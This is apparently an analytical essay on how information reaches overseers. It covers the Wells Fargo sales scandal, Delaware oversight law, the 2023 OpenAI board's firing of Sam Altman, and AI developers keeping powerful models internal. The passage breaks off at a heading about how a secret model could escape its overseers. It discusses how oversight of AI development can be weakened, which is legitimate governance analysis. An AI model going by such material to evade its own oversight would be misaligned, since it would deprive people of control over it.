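| Number | What it counted | When directors received it |
|---|---|---|
| 230 | Dismissals from one investigation, 2013 to 2014 | May 2015 |
| 2,522 | All dismissals and resignations over sales practices in the retail bank, 2013 to 2014 | Available in May 2015, but left out |
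| 2,770 | The same, January 2014 to May 2016 | In two parts, May and July 2016 (audit committee only) |
| About 5,300 | Dismissals over sales practices, January 2011 to early March 2016 | 8 September 2016 |

The first two rows are the fair comparison because they cover the same two years. They show that management gave the committee about an eleventh of the total, not the twenty-third that the headline figures imply. The directors said they first learned of the 5,300 from the settlement. That is true of the five-year total, but the last two rows show that by July the audit committee had seen more than half as many cases, from a period less than half as long.

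Even the full count would have understated the problem, because it included only people whom the bank had caught. According to the OCC's charges, about 30,000 employees a month showed signs of making sham deposits after monitoring resumed in July 2014, but an average of only three of them met the bank's threshold for investigation. These signs were not proof, so nobody knows how many of the 30,000 had done anything wrong. The retail bank had paused this monitoring for about seven months before that, partly because executives were worried about how many people it was dismissing. A director who asked only for the number of dismissals would have seen a drop that did not reflect any improvement in employees' honesty.

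### From suspicion to settlement

The directors questioned what they heard in May. Management hired outside consultants to review sales practices and estimate the harm to customers. In October 2015 the full board spent most of a meeting on the subject, and many directors thought Tolstedt was playing down the problem. In December Hernandez and Stephen Sanger, the lead independent director, had dinner with Stumpf in Washington and told him that Tolstedt could no longer lead the retail bank effectively.

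In February 2016 the board's pay committee met to set executives' compensation for 2015. Several directors objected to treating Tolstedt like her colleagues, but Stumpf insisted and the committee gave way. Its members still had the figure of 230 in mind. The audit committee didn't receive the real totals for 2014 and 2015 until May, when the ethics office provided them after directors had asked that office to become more involved.

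Tolstedt left her post at the end of July. On 8 September the bank agreed to pay $185 million to the city and two federal regulators, and within a week it announced that it would end retail sales targets.

### How each department held a part

The May 2015 memo explains only one year of the board's ignorance. The retail bank had been firing employees for faking sales since at least 2000. For most of that time, nobody below the directors had put the facts together, so the board stayed uninformed without anyone having to mislead it.

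Wells Fargo told the heads of its businesses to "run it like you own it", and each business had its own risk and personnel staff, who answered to its head. Claudia Russ Anderson, the retail bank's risk officer, reported to its head, Carrie Tolstedt. Russ Anderson had only a secondary reporting line to the central risk department, which could advise the retail bank but not give it orders. In 2012 Lisa Stevens, the head of the West Coast branches, told Michael Loughlin, the company's chief risk officer, that the sales targets were unrealistic. Tolstedt told her to stop talking to him. Loughlin thought the instruction was "ridiculous", but Stevens reported to Tolstedt.

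Each central department saw only part of the problem, and that part looked small. Company lawyers mostly saw lawsuits from dismissed employees, and over one 18-month period they settled all of these for less than $1 million in total. Personnel staff had records of the dismissals but no system for adding them up. The internal auditors checked whether the bank detected and punished cheating. They rated the process "Effective" because the bank was firing people, so a rise in dismissals would have looked like further evidence that the process worked.

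Several executives knew that the retail bank was dismissing about 1,000 people a year, but they thought this was low for such a large workforce. The dismissals amounted to about 1% of employees, and Stumpf took this to mean that the other 99% were behaving properly. Wells Fargo's directors later pointed out that the 1% included only those who were caught, and that the bank was dismissing another 1% every year.

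A 2004 report shows how a warning could be lost without anyone suppressing it. In it, an investigator wrote that sales-cheating cases had risen from 63 in 2000 to a projected 680 in 2004, that employees cheated because they feared for their jobs, and that the bank should consider reducing or dropping its targets. The report went to the chief auditor, a senior lawyer and others. A task force then discussed it, but the memo the task force wrote about its work that December, to Tolstedt and another executive, left out the investigator's findings. Shearman & Sterling found no sign that the report went any higher.

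### The evidence of intent

The strongest evidence of deliberate concealment concerns the regulator, the OCC, and much of it involves the same memo, which the bank also gave to the agency. Tolstedt later pleaded guilty to obstructing a bank examination. Prosecutors based the charge on the May 2015 memo, which omitted the number of dismissals and how narrow the monitoring was. She received probation, including six months of home confinement.

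The case against Russ Anderson is less settled. The OCC's *Final Decision of the Comptroller of the Currency* (2025) found that she had misled examiners and repeatedly played down the problem inside the bank. Before the executives' meeting in April 2014, colleagues wanted a slide on what was going wrong. The decision quotes an email in which she preferred to cover it verbally, "because this deck is subject to the regulators review". She did not cover it at the meeting, and told the executives that the controls were adequate. A year later, asked about a memo for the Risk Committee that would also go to the OCC, she wrote that she would "prefer we keep it to a minimum".

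The OCC fined her $10 million and banned her from banking. She appealed, and the two sides settled in October 2025 before any judge had ruled on the appeal (U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit, *Stipulation of Dismissal*, 2025). American Banker's *OCC settles its last remaining Wells Fargo case for $0* reports that she paid nothing and may work at a bank again if she shows the bank's chief executive the settlement order. She denies the allegations and argues that 5,300 dismissals in five years, across 6,000 branches, was a good record for a sales organisation. The emails are genuine, but no court has tested the OCC's interpretation of them.

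Wells Fargo's directors thought that Tolstedt and Russ Anderson's motive was probably to be free to fix the problem on their own terms, rather than to encourage cheating. This is a guess, because Tolstedt declined to be interviewed, but it fits the earlier argument that managers withhold information when they could lose control by sharing it. Stumpf, who had asked for the missing numbers, told the OCC under oath that the memo misled the board, "whether intentionally or not".

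### Did the directors press hard enough?

Many critics thought the directors' report was too easy on the board. Bloxham (2017), in *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers*, argued that it largely ignored the board's central role, and Canadian HR Reporter's *Wells Fargo board's report is too kind to itself* made a similar complaint. The shareholder adviser ISS recommended voting against 12 of the 15 directors, according to Fox Business' *Wells Claws Back $75 Million More From Ex-Executives*.

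The four directors in charge of the investigation, listed in a summary from the California State Assembly, had an obvious conflict of interest. They included Hernandez, whose own committee had received the misleading briefing, and Sanger, who by then chaired the board. Sanger had been a director since 2003, according to Financial Advisor's *Best Banker in America Blamed for Wells Fargo Sales Scandal*. The same four were also responsible for advising the board on whether to accept shareholders' demands to sue its own members. Their report repeatedly shows Hernandez asking the right question, which may well be accurate, but he helped to write the report.

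The report does concede that the board should have centralized risk management sooner, insisted on more detailed plans from management, and pushed Stumpf harder to replace Tolstedt. It omits the failure that seems most telling, which is that the committee asked for a number in May 2015, received a different one, and took a year to get the right one. A written request to the head of internal investigations would probably have produced the right number in a day.

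Directors had other clues. The second Los Angeles Times article drew on interviews with 35 current and former employees in nine states, so it was unlikely that the problem was confined to Southern California. James Richards, who had run the bank's work on financial crime, testified that he told the audit committee the retail bank was dismissing 14 people every working day. That is about 3,500 a year, far more than the sales cases, so it presumably included dismissals for other reasons. If the committee heard this before May 2015, the figure of 230 dismissals over two years should have seemed odd. Richards recalled that Russ Anderson was "extremely irritated" with him for sharing the daily figure and said it lacked context.

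Other criticisms rely more on hindsight. The House Committee on Financial Services' *Republican Staff Report* describes "red flags everywhere", starting with the 2004 investigation, but there is no evidence that the directors ever saw that investigation. The emails, Stumpf's testimony and Tolstedt's plea independently support the central claim of the directors' report, that management misinformed them in May 2015.

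### The duty to have a reporting system

Wells Fargo's parent company is incorporated in Delaware, as are OpenAI's main business and Anthropic. Delaware law requires directors to try to make sure that important information reaches them.

The duty takes its name from *Caremark*, a 1996 case about a health-care company whose employees had paid doctors what prosecutors regarded as illegal rewards for referring patients. The company pleaded guilty to fraud and paid about $250 million, and shareholders sued the directors for not noticing. The judge, William Allen, held that directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting whether the company obeys the law. Caremark's directors had done so. Managers had told them that lawyers had approved the standard contracts and that sales staff were trained in the law, and an outside auditor had found no serious weakness in the company's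 controls. Allen thought the claim was weak and approved a settlement that paid shareholders nothing.

In 2006 Delaware's Supreme Court confirmed that directors can break this duty either by making no real attempt to set up a reporting system or by having one and consciously ignoring it. For years, courts dismissed most such claims at an early stage.

In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a claim against a company's directors survived. Blue Bell, which made only ice cream, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. According to the complaint, its board had no committee on food safety, no regular time for discussing it and no rule requiring managers to report on it. Managers had passed on some favourable news about hygiene but not the reports of contamination. Blue Bell replied that it followed government food rules and that managers regularly briefed the board on operations.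 The Supreme Court held that this was not enough, because the directors had made no effort of their own to monitor a "mission critical" risk. The safety of a new model would probably count as "mission critical" for an AI developer.

The Boeing decision of 2021 applied this reasoning to a much larger company. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft had crashed within five months, killing 346 people. No board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, and directors heard about it mainly when managers chose to raise it. Employees' safety complaints had no route to the board. After the first crash, the directors accepted the chief executive's assurance that the aircraft was safe, and their first call about the crash was optional. The judge, Morgan Zurn, allowed shareholders to sue both for the board's lack of a system for monitoring safety and for its failure to heed the warning of the first crash.

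### Why the duty is hard to enforce

Allen called this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win a case, and it remains difficult. Shareholders have to show bad faith, meaning that directors knew they were failing in their duty. Carelessness is not enough, and Delaware also lets companies excuse directors from paying damages for it, which most large companies do.

The claim belongs to the company, so the board normally decides whether to bring it. To take that decision away from the board, shareholders must also cite specific facts showing that most directors could not judge the matter fairly, and they must do this before they can question any witnesses. They usually gather those facts by using a limited legal right to inspect company records.

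This makes the board's written record unusually important. Blue Bell's minutes helped the shareholders because they showed so little discussion of food safety. Wells Fargo's would have shown a Risk Committee, quarterly reports, sales practices marked "High" and a chair asking pointed questions. By the standard of *Marchand* that is a real reporting system, even though the division it was supposed to monitor could decide what went into it. Reassuring answers in a selective briefing can mislead directors and also protect them in court, because the directors can truthfully say that they asked and were reassured. They also cannot have consciously ignored a warning that managers kept from them.

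In 2017 a federal judge in California refused to dismiss the Wells Fargo shareholders' case against the directors because the complaint listed so many warnings, and in 2019 the parties settled for $240 million. Boeing's directors settled for $237.5 million. Insurers paid in both cases, and neither case went to trial, so no court decided whether the directors had broken their duty.

Managers may also be liable. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, a Delaware judge held that senior officers have their own oversight duty, which includes reporting serious warning signs upwards. But a claim for breach of that duty also belongs to the company, and a misled board may have quicker remedies. Wells Fargo's directors cancelled or reclaimed about $69 million of Stumpf's pay and $66 million of Tolstedt's, but only after the settlement had made the numbers public.

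## The OpenAI board and Sam Altman, 2022 to 2023

OpenAI's directors dismissed a chief executive they no longer trusted, something Wells Fargo's directors had been slow to do, but he was back within a week. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI (2023) announced that Sam Altman was leaving because he had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The company said this had hindered the board's "ability to exercise its responsibilities", but gave no examples.

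The board had six members at the time. Three were OpenAI managers: Altman, board chair Greg Brockman, and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were independent directors: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Sutskever sided with the independent directors, and the four of them dismissed Altman, removed him and Brockman from the board, and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive.

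The board of a nonprofit governed everything OpenAI did. The nonprofit's mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, a form of AI more capable than people, benefits all of humanity. A board that works for shareholders can check what managers say against audited accounts and a share price, but OpenAI's directors had no such figures for checking whether a model had gone through its safety review. That information was held in internal records and by staff who worked for Altman. Helen Toner, a former director, has said that Altman was the board's main source of information about the company.

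False statements would have harmed such a board more than omissions. Treating silence as bad news, as in Milgrom's argument, protects a board only if managers cannot misreport. Once directors think an answer may be untrue, asking more questions doesn't help unless they can check the answers elsewhere.

### Six allegations

Toner gave her first long interview about the firing on a podcast in May 2024. She said Altman had for years withheld information, misrepresented what was happening at the company and in some cases lied outright to the board (Fortune, 2024). Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, added details from insiders in a book about OpenAI. More details came out in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, which went to trial in spring 2026.

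The allegations differ in what Altman is supposed to have done and whom he misinformed:

| Subject | Omission or false statement | Who lacked the truth | Where the allegation comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch of ChatGPT, November 2022 | Omission | The board | Toner, with support from another former director |
| Ownership of the OpenAI Startup Fund | Omission | The board | Toner and Hagey |
| Safety approval of three GPT-4 features, winter 2022 | False statement | The board | Hagey |
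| Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India | Omission | The board | Hagey |
| Safety review of GPT-4 Turbo | False statement | Murati | Murati and Sutskever's memo |
| Toner's research paper, October 2023 | False statements | Other directors | Toner |

Toner said the board had no advance notice of ChatGPT's launch and "learned about ChatGPT on Twitter". Shivon Zilis, also a director at the time, supported this at the trial, testifying that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Zilis was not a neutral witness, since she works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, but her account matches the one Toner had given two years earlier.

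The failure to tell the board about ChatGPT before its launch probably seemed less serious then than it does now. OpenAI released ChatGPT quietly as a "research preview", and few people expected it to become one of the best-known products in the world, so a manager could have failed to mention it without meaning to hide anything. The directors might well have approved the launch, but they had no chance to ask about it beforehand.

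*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from Hagey's book, says the directors were surprised to learn that Altman personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund. Toner complained that he had not told them this while presenting himself as an independent director with no financial interest in the company. Her side later clarified that he had withheld information about the fund's launch and his ownership of it, but had not lied about either.

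Legal ownership of a fund does not show how much of its profit the owner will receive, so the size of this conflict of interest is unclear. But the directors needed to know about it to judge for themselves. They also had to decide whether to approve deals with other companies in which Altman had a stake. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyers pointed at the trial to OpenAI's dealings with the payments company Stripe, the chip maker Cerebras and the fusion company Helion. Altman has repeatedly said that he has no direct stake in OpenAI, and he confirmed in court that he has an indirect one through Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to run.

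A joint OpenAI and Microsoft committee reviewed new models for safety. According to Hagey, Altman told the board in winter 2022 that this committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one.

This is the easiest of the six to check, because the committee either approved the features or did not. If Hagey's account is right, the statement was false and concerned what a safety-minded board most needed to know. But Altman might have made a mistake, such as confusing features the committee had discussed with features it had approved. No public record shows what he had been told when he spoke.

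Microsoft also tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval, and Hagey reports that Altman did not tell the board. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists this among the "red flags" that led to the firing. Because Microsoft ran the test, how much this counts against Altman depends on when he found out. Either way, the committee failed to control the use of a model it was supposed to review, and the board didn't know.

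In recorded testimony that the jury heard in May 2026, Murati said Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass an internal safety board. This was incorrect, according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. The model appears to be GPT-4 Turbo, because in a 2023 memo for the directors, Sutskever accused Altman of lying to Murati about a colleague's view of that model's safety review.

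Murati testified to this first-hand and under oath, so it is one of the better-supported allegations. But she was a manager, not a director, so it is not an example of Altman misleading the board. It mattered to the directors because they relied on the safety review taking place, and an executive who believed the lawyers had waived it would have had no reason to insist on it. It is unclear whether the model skipped the review in the end. Sutskever, who made the accusation, said in 2025 that he did not know.

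**Toner's paper.** In October 2023 Toner published a paper that criticised OpenAI and praised its competitor Anthropic. She says Altman then lied to other directors to get her off the board. If she is right, this was the most serious of the six incidents for the board's independence, because he used false information to try to change who oversaw him.

Altman had some reason to be annoyed. Sutskever testified that he had found Toner's paper "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish, and that he had discussed her removal with Altman and at one point supported it. So there was a real disagreement about Toner's conduct, apart from anything untrue Altman may have said about it. Toner also had a personal interest in the outcome, because she was judging Altman while he wanted her off the board.

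Altman told the jury that he disagreed with testimony portraying him as dishonest. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he said (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, 2026). When Toner's podcast came out, Bret Taylor, by then the board's chair, said he was disappointed that she kept returning to the subject. He cited a law firm's review of the firing and the employees who had wanted Altman back, but did not dispute her particular claims.

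### Screenshots and a 52-page memo

The directors had been trying for some time to improve how information reached them, but most of their evidence came from two executives who approached them in the autumn of 2023. Toner testified that this began when Sutskever contacted her to confide his concerns. The two had had little contact before then. In a deposition on 1 October 2025, Sutskever recalled seeing McCauley at OpenAI's offices about as often as the board met, and he found it hard to say how well she or Toner knew the company's operations.

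Sutskever, an OpenAI executive and board member, had been thinking about Altman's removal for at least a year. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that he said at the trial he had spent about a year gathering evidence. He did not tell the other directors about his serious doubts during that time because, he explained in the deposition, removing Altman was not feasible while most of the board was friendly with Altman. Several directors then left for unrelated reasons.

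After several conversations, one of the independent directors, probably D'Angelo, asked Sutskever whether he had screenshots. Sutskever put together a 52-page memo. On the first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", and of undermining his executives and setting them against each other. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. They included her review of Altman's performance and messages between Altman and Brockman. Sutskever also wrote a separate memo criticising Brockman.

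He sent the memo about Altman only to the three independent directors, in an email that would disappear after it was read. Asked why he had not sent it to Altman, he said that if Altman had known of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". Toner has said that the directors also expected Altman to fight them as soon as he suspected anything, so they told almost nobody except their lawyers.

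The directors were now applying a need-to-know rule themselves, which limited what they could find out. The memo suggested other people they could talk to, including Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder. Sutskever did not know whether anyone had done so and recalled no discussion of it. He had not spoken to most of the people named in his examples. When OpenAI's lawyer asked him why not, he said it had not occurred to him. Each interview would have produced better evidence, but the person interviewed might also have warned Altman.

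One claim in the memo shows the risk of relying on secondhand accounts. Sutskever wrote that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. He had heard this from Murati, who was passing on a conversation with Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, so the story had gone through at least three people before the directors read it. Toner repeated a version of it on the podcast in 2024, saying that Y Combinator had fired Altman. Paul Graham, a Y Combinator co-founder, said this was wrong. He said Y Combinator had told Altman that he could not run both organisations, and Altman had chosen OpenAI.

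Graham and Altman are on good terms, and asking someone to choose between two jobs can be a polite way to remove them from one. But the directors could have asked Graham or Lightcap before relying on the story. Sutskever said in the deposition that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", and that second-hand knowledge should lead to further investigation.

Sutskever's memo was also a selective briefing, though he used it against management rather than to protect it. He thought the board should fire Altman, and he chose the evidence. In the earlier example of ten safety tests, a trusting board that saw only the four failures would have put the chance that the system was unsafe at 98%, when the full results supported 85%. The directors had good reason to distrust Altman's version of events, but his critics' version may also have been incomplete, and the directors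 had no independent way to check either.

The directors also had evidence besides the memo, since some of them had direct experience of the ChatGPT launch, the startup fund and the claim about GPT-4's safety approvals. Toner told the court that there was "no one single cause", and that the directors had spoken of "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty, his candour and his resistance to oversight. She said on the podcast that Altman could explain each incident, but that after enough of them the directors could no longer believe him.

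### Five days in November

The directors had the votes to dismiss Altman, and nobody has seriously disputed their right to do it. They lost because the people whose cooperation they needed had to take their word for the reasons. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, information that was hard, meaning that a listener could verify it, had become soft by the time it reached staff and investors.

The announcement on Friday 17 November surprised almost all of them. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* describes how the company's leaders then tried to explain it to employees. On Saturday, Lightcap said the board had not fired Altman over malfeasance or anything to do with the company's "financial, business, safety or security/privacy practices". He called the firing "a breakdown in communication between Sam and the board". On Sunday evening Emmett Shear, whom the board had just named to replace Murati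 as chief executive, said the board had not acted over any specific disagreement on safety.

These messages ruled out the explanations that staff would have found most serious and left poor communication as the only reason given. They may have been literally accurate, since the directors' complaint was that they could not trust what Altman told them, including about safety reviews, which is different from a disagreement about whether a product was safe. But an employee who heard only that safety was not the reason could not have guessed that directors believed Altman had misreported a safety committee's decisions.

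Even the people who had supplied the evidence did not defend the decision. Murati testified that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive, although she thought he had undermined her and at times deceived her. She pressed the directors to justify the decision more fully because she feared OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". She also stayed in touch with Altman that weekend, and answered "Sam this is very bad" when he texted to ask whether things were moving in a good or bad direction.

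The directors also had trouble agreeing on what they wanted instead. That weekend they spoke to Anthropic about a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would take over OpenAI. Sutskever testified that he was very unhappy with the idea, that the others were more supportive, and that the talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. At a meeting with the directors, OpenAI's executives argued that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. Her reply is defensible, since the nonprofit exists to benefit humanity, but it was unlikely to reassure people whose jobs were at stake and who had not been told what Altman had done.

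Most of the staff signed a letter asking for Altman's reinstatement. Taylor later said that more than 95% of employees wanted Altman back. Microsoft had offered to hire Altman, Brockman and other OpenAI employees into a new subsidiary. Sutskever also signed the letter, and said in 2026 that he had done so to try to keep the company from being destroyed. He had not expected employees to feel strongly about the firing either way.

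By 21 November the directors had agreed to rehire Altman. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their board seats. D'Angelo stayed, new directors joined him, and Altman joined them in March 2024.

The threat of mass resignations at OpenAI strengthened the chief executive against his overseers, whereas a similar threat in the 2004 dispute over the surveillance programme had strengthened the lawyers who were checking the White House. Most of the OpenAI employees who threatened to resign had seen none of the directors' evidence.

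### Why the directors kept quiet

The directors' silence hurt them more than it would have hurt a company keeping its results from rivals. Staff knew that the board wanted to persuade them and assumed it would have shown them any strong evidence, so many concluded from its silence that it had none. A wary board should draw the same inference about a silent manager. Here the inference was wrong, or at least too simple, because the board had evidence and also had reasons to withhold it.

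One likely reason the directors did not publish their evidence is that it would have exposed the people who provided it. The screenshots came largely from Murati, who was running the company, and showed private conversations between named colleagues. Toner has said that people at OpenAI were very afraid of going against Altman, and that he had a history of retaliating against critics. Sutskever said he had used disappearing email because he worried that the memos would leak. The directors would have needed their sources' permission to publish much of the evidence, and by the weekend neither Murati nor Sutskever fully supported them.

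The complaint was even harder to explain because the directors cared about the number of incidents and what they added up to, while each incident alone sounded trivial or had an innocent explanation. An employee told only that Altman had not announced a chatbot to the board would have thought it a poor reason to fire him. To convince anyone, the directors would have needed to present many incidents together, with enough detail to check them.

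The board's secrecy before firing Altman made the decision almost impossible to defend afterwards. The independent directors had been considering his removal for more than a month, which gave them time to write a fuller statement, decide what they could safely disclose and ask Murati and Sutskever to support it in writing. But they thought that any of these steps might alert him. Sutskever later called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience.

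Joshua Achiam of OpenAI has argued that the directors meant well and did not deserve hatred, but that they owed everyone affected a clear and convincing explanation, even if firing Altman had been right. His argument seems right. Secrecy before 17 November let the directors act by surprise, an advantage they needed for a day at most. Secrecy afterwards was much harder to justify, at least for facts that did not depend on a frightened witness.

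The directors would have done best to disclose the decisions on the three GPT-4 features. They could have told staff what Altman had said and which features the joint committee had approved, and people who worked on GPT-4 could have checked the account. No private messages were involved. Unlike the phrase "not consistently candid", the example would also have explained why a lack of candour mattered to a board with a safety mission.

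Better evidence might not have saved the directors, because employees had strong reasons to want Altman back that were unrelated to his honesty. Many held shares and expected a chance to sell some of them, and those shares would have become worthless if the company collapsed. Toner has said that staff were offered a choice between Altman's return and the end of OpenAI. Someone who believed that could have accepted every allegation and still signed the letter. But better evidence might still have persuaded Murati, the interim chief executive, to side with the board, and staff would then have found it much harder to rally against the directors.

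According to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI #12*, the story that fears about future AI led to the firing was false, and was spread largely by Altman's allies and by people hostile to anyone with such fears. The directors made the story easier to spread by not explaining their real reasons. Employees and reporters had to piece together an explanation from rumours and from Altman's side, which was free to talk.

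### The WilmerHale review

The new board ordered an outside review of the firing. OpenAI (2023) announced that a committee of two new directors, Taylor and the economist Larry Summers, had interviewed several law firms and chosen WilmerHale. Starting on 8 December 2023, the firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including former directors and executives.

OpenAI published a summary of WilmerHale's findings in March 2024. The firm had reviewed the events of 17 November, the problems people had raised with the old board, and others it found itself. It concluded that there had been "a breakdown in trust" between the old board and Altman, and that the board's announcement had accurately described its decision and reasons. According to the summary, the directors had not acted out of concern about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's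 finances, or its statements to investors, customers and partners. They had expected the firing to ease management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company.

WilmerHale criticised the directors for dismissing Altman on a shortened timetable, without warning key stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving him a chance to respond. It found that they had "acted within [their] broad discretion", but also that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

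The review's finding that Altman's conduct did not mandate removal means that the board was not obliged to fire him for it. It does not mean that his conduct was honest or that firing him was unreasonable. The same review found that the directors had been within their rights and had reported their own reasons accurately. The published summary does not state whether Altman made any particular false statement.

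The finding about safety is also narrower than it first appears. It seems to conflict with Toner's claim that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about safety processes several times. Both can be true if the directors did not think any product was dangerous but could no longer rely on what Altman said about safety. A board in that position has a safety problem even if every model released so far is harmless, because it could not count on finding out in time if the next one were dangerous.

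Taylor and Summers had joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back, so critics could reasonably ask whether they wanted a finding that would reopen the dispute. There is no evidence that they steered the review. WilmerHale interviewed Sutskever, who said in 2025 that he had no reason to doubt the two directors' independence, though he felt too far removed from the review to judge its integrity. The review's larger weakness is that OpenAI kept the full report private. The public received a summary from the board that had just expressed "full confidence" in Altman, and has had no way to see what the summary left out.

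The new board changed some of the conditions that had left the old one dependent on a few executives. It set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline for employees and contractors, tightened its conflict-of-interest policy and created more committees. With a hotline, someone in Murati's position could report a problem without handing screenshots to a colleague. The directors would still need someone to investigate whether the report was true. The safety committee's rights to information, agreed in 2025, address that problem more directly.

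### The testimony of 2026

Musk's lawsuit was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose by becoming a for-profit company. He had helped found it and given it about $38 million. The firing was a side issue, but Musk's lawyers used it to attack Altman's credibility, so several of the people involved gave their first public testimony about it.

Toner and McCauley testified about the decision. Murati said that Altman had a habit of "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". Sutskever stood by his memo and said that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including building safe AI. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, began his cross-examination by asking Altman whether he was completely trustworthy. "I believe so," Altman replied. Molo said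 that people Altman had done business with had called him deceptive and a liar, and Altman answered, "I have heard people say that."

All of these witnesses had a personal interest in the dispute. Toner and McCauley had lost their board seats in it, and Murati and Sutskever now run AI companies that compete with OpenAI. But Sutskever also had good financial reasons to avoid criticising Altman, because he still owned a stake in OpenAI worth about $7 billion and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers. Murati had wanted Altman to stay. The two executives felt very differently about the firing, yet both said under oath that Altman had been deceptive, which supports the directors' account.

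Much of the testimony was nevertheless about how Altman treated his colleagues. Sutskever called it lying when Altman told him and another researcher different things about how the company would be run, but it may also have been indecision or an attempt to keep two ambitious people happy. The statements about safety approvals matter more for the board's purposes, and the public evidence for them comes mainly from Hagey's insiders and Murati's testimony about a single model.

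The trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI ended on 18 May 2026. After three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took two hours to find that Musk had filed his claims too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). They therefore did not need to decide whether Altman had misled his directors, and Fortune (2026) noted that they had not ruled on whether OpenAI had violated its original nonprofit structure. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, though the judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult.

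## Unreleased AI models kept to a small circle

OpenAI's directors learned about ChatGPT late, from Twitter, but they were bound to find out because a product launch is public. If only a company's own staff use a model, the directors can't learn about it from a launch.

### Models that are not for sale

For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies, who told her that both have unreleased models far more powerful than the ones they sell. Some of these models' capabilities are public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude, the company's family of models, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to prove for more than 150 years. Two months earlier, OpenAI had revealed that an unreleased model stronger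 than its Astra had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

Many employees no longer believe that the strongest models can be made safe enough to release. Mills reported a debate at both companies over whether to keep future models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all. One idea is to offer outsiders only products built on the models, for fields such as science and mathematics. Her sources are unnamed, and neither company has announced such a policy. Anthropic's spokesperson told her that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company's responsibility also covers training and its own use of models.

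A company's safety committee may never review a model that the company doesn't intend to release, even though withholding it from the public sounds cautious and does keep it away from criminals.

A company can keep a model internal and still disclose that it exists. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an unreleased "Model 2" in the latest of its regular reports on the dangers of its models. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that staff were using it heavily for coding, generating data and long autonomous tasks. Anthropic had no plans to release it and said that it routinely trains exploratory versions it never intends to sell. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* quotes the company's description of Model 2 as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5", then its top model.

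That report disclosed that Model 2 existed and that Anthropic was less sure than before how to assess it. The company's most concrete tests had stopped registering improvements. The news could also have been months old. According to Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), the company publishes risk reports every three to six months, so employees could use a new model for up to half a year before the public reads about it. Anthropic's directors and trustees may well hear sooner, but the publication schedule doesn't guarantee it.

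### Who inside the company knows

Developers also keep secrets from their own employees. In July 2025 the Financial Times described how OpenAI had tightened its security. According to The Decoder's summary of the article, employees could work only on projects they had been specifically cleared for, a practice known as "information tenting". When OpenAI was developing its o1 model under the codename Strawberry, the people working on it could discuss it only with colleagues who also had access to the project. The company also kept internal systems offline unless someone explicitly approved a connection, and controlled access with biometric checks.

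Several unnamed people close to OpenAI told the Financial Times that the restrictions were a response to the threat of espionage. According to OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*, OpenAI had been strengthening its security since the previous year but moved faster after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) traces OpenAI's grievance to the allegation that DeepSeek trained its model on data from ChatGPT.

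OpenAI's need-to-know rules resembled those Groves used, but without military enforcement. They applied to employees, and none of these accounts suggests that OpenAI hid o1 from its board. Such rules can still affect what a board learns, because overseers in earlier cases often got their first hint from someone who was not supposed to be their source. James Baker heard of the surveillance programme from an FBI colleague, and OpenAI's directors got their screenshots from two executives. Under need-to-know rules, a safety researcher who would notice a missing test may not be allowed to know that the model exists.

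An overseer who hears only from senior management can also miss disagreement from employees below it. Several employees of leading AI companies told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the safety risks were. The executives might reply that only they see the whole company, and a board would want to hear both views.

### How a secret model could escape its overseers

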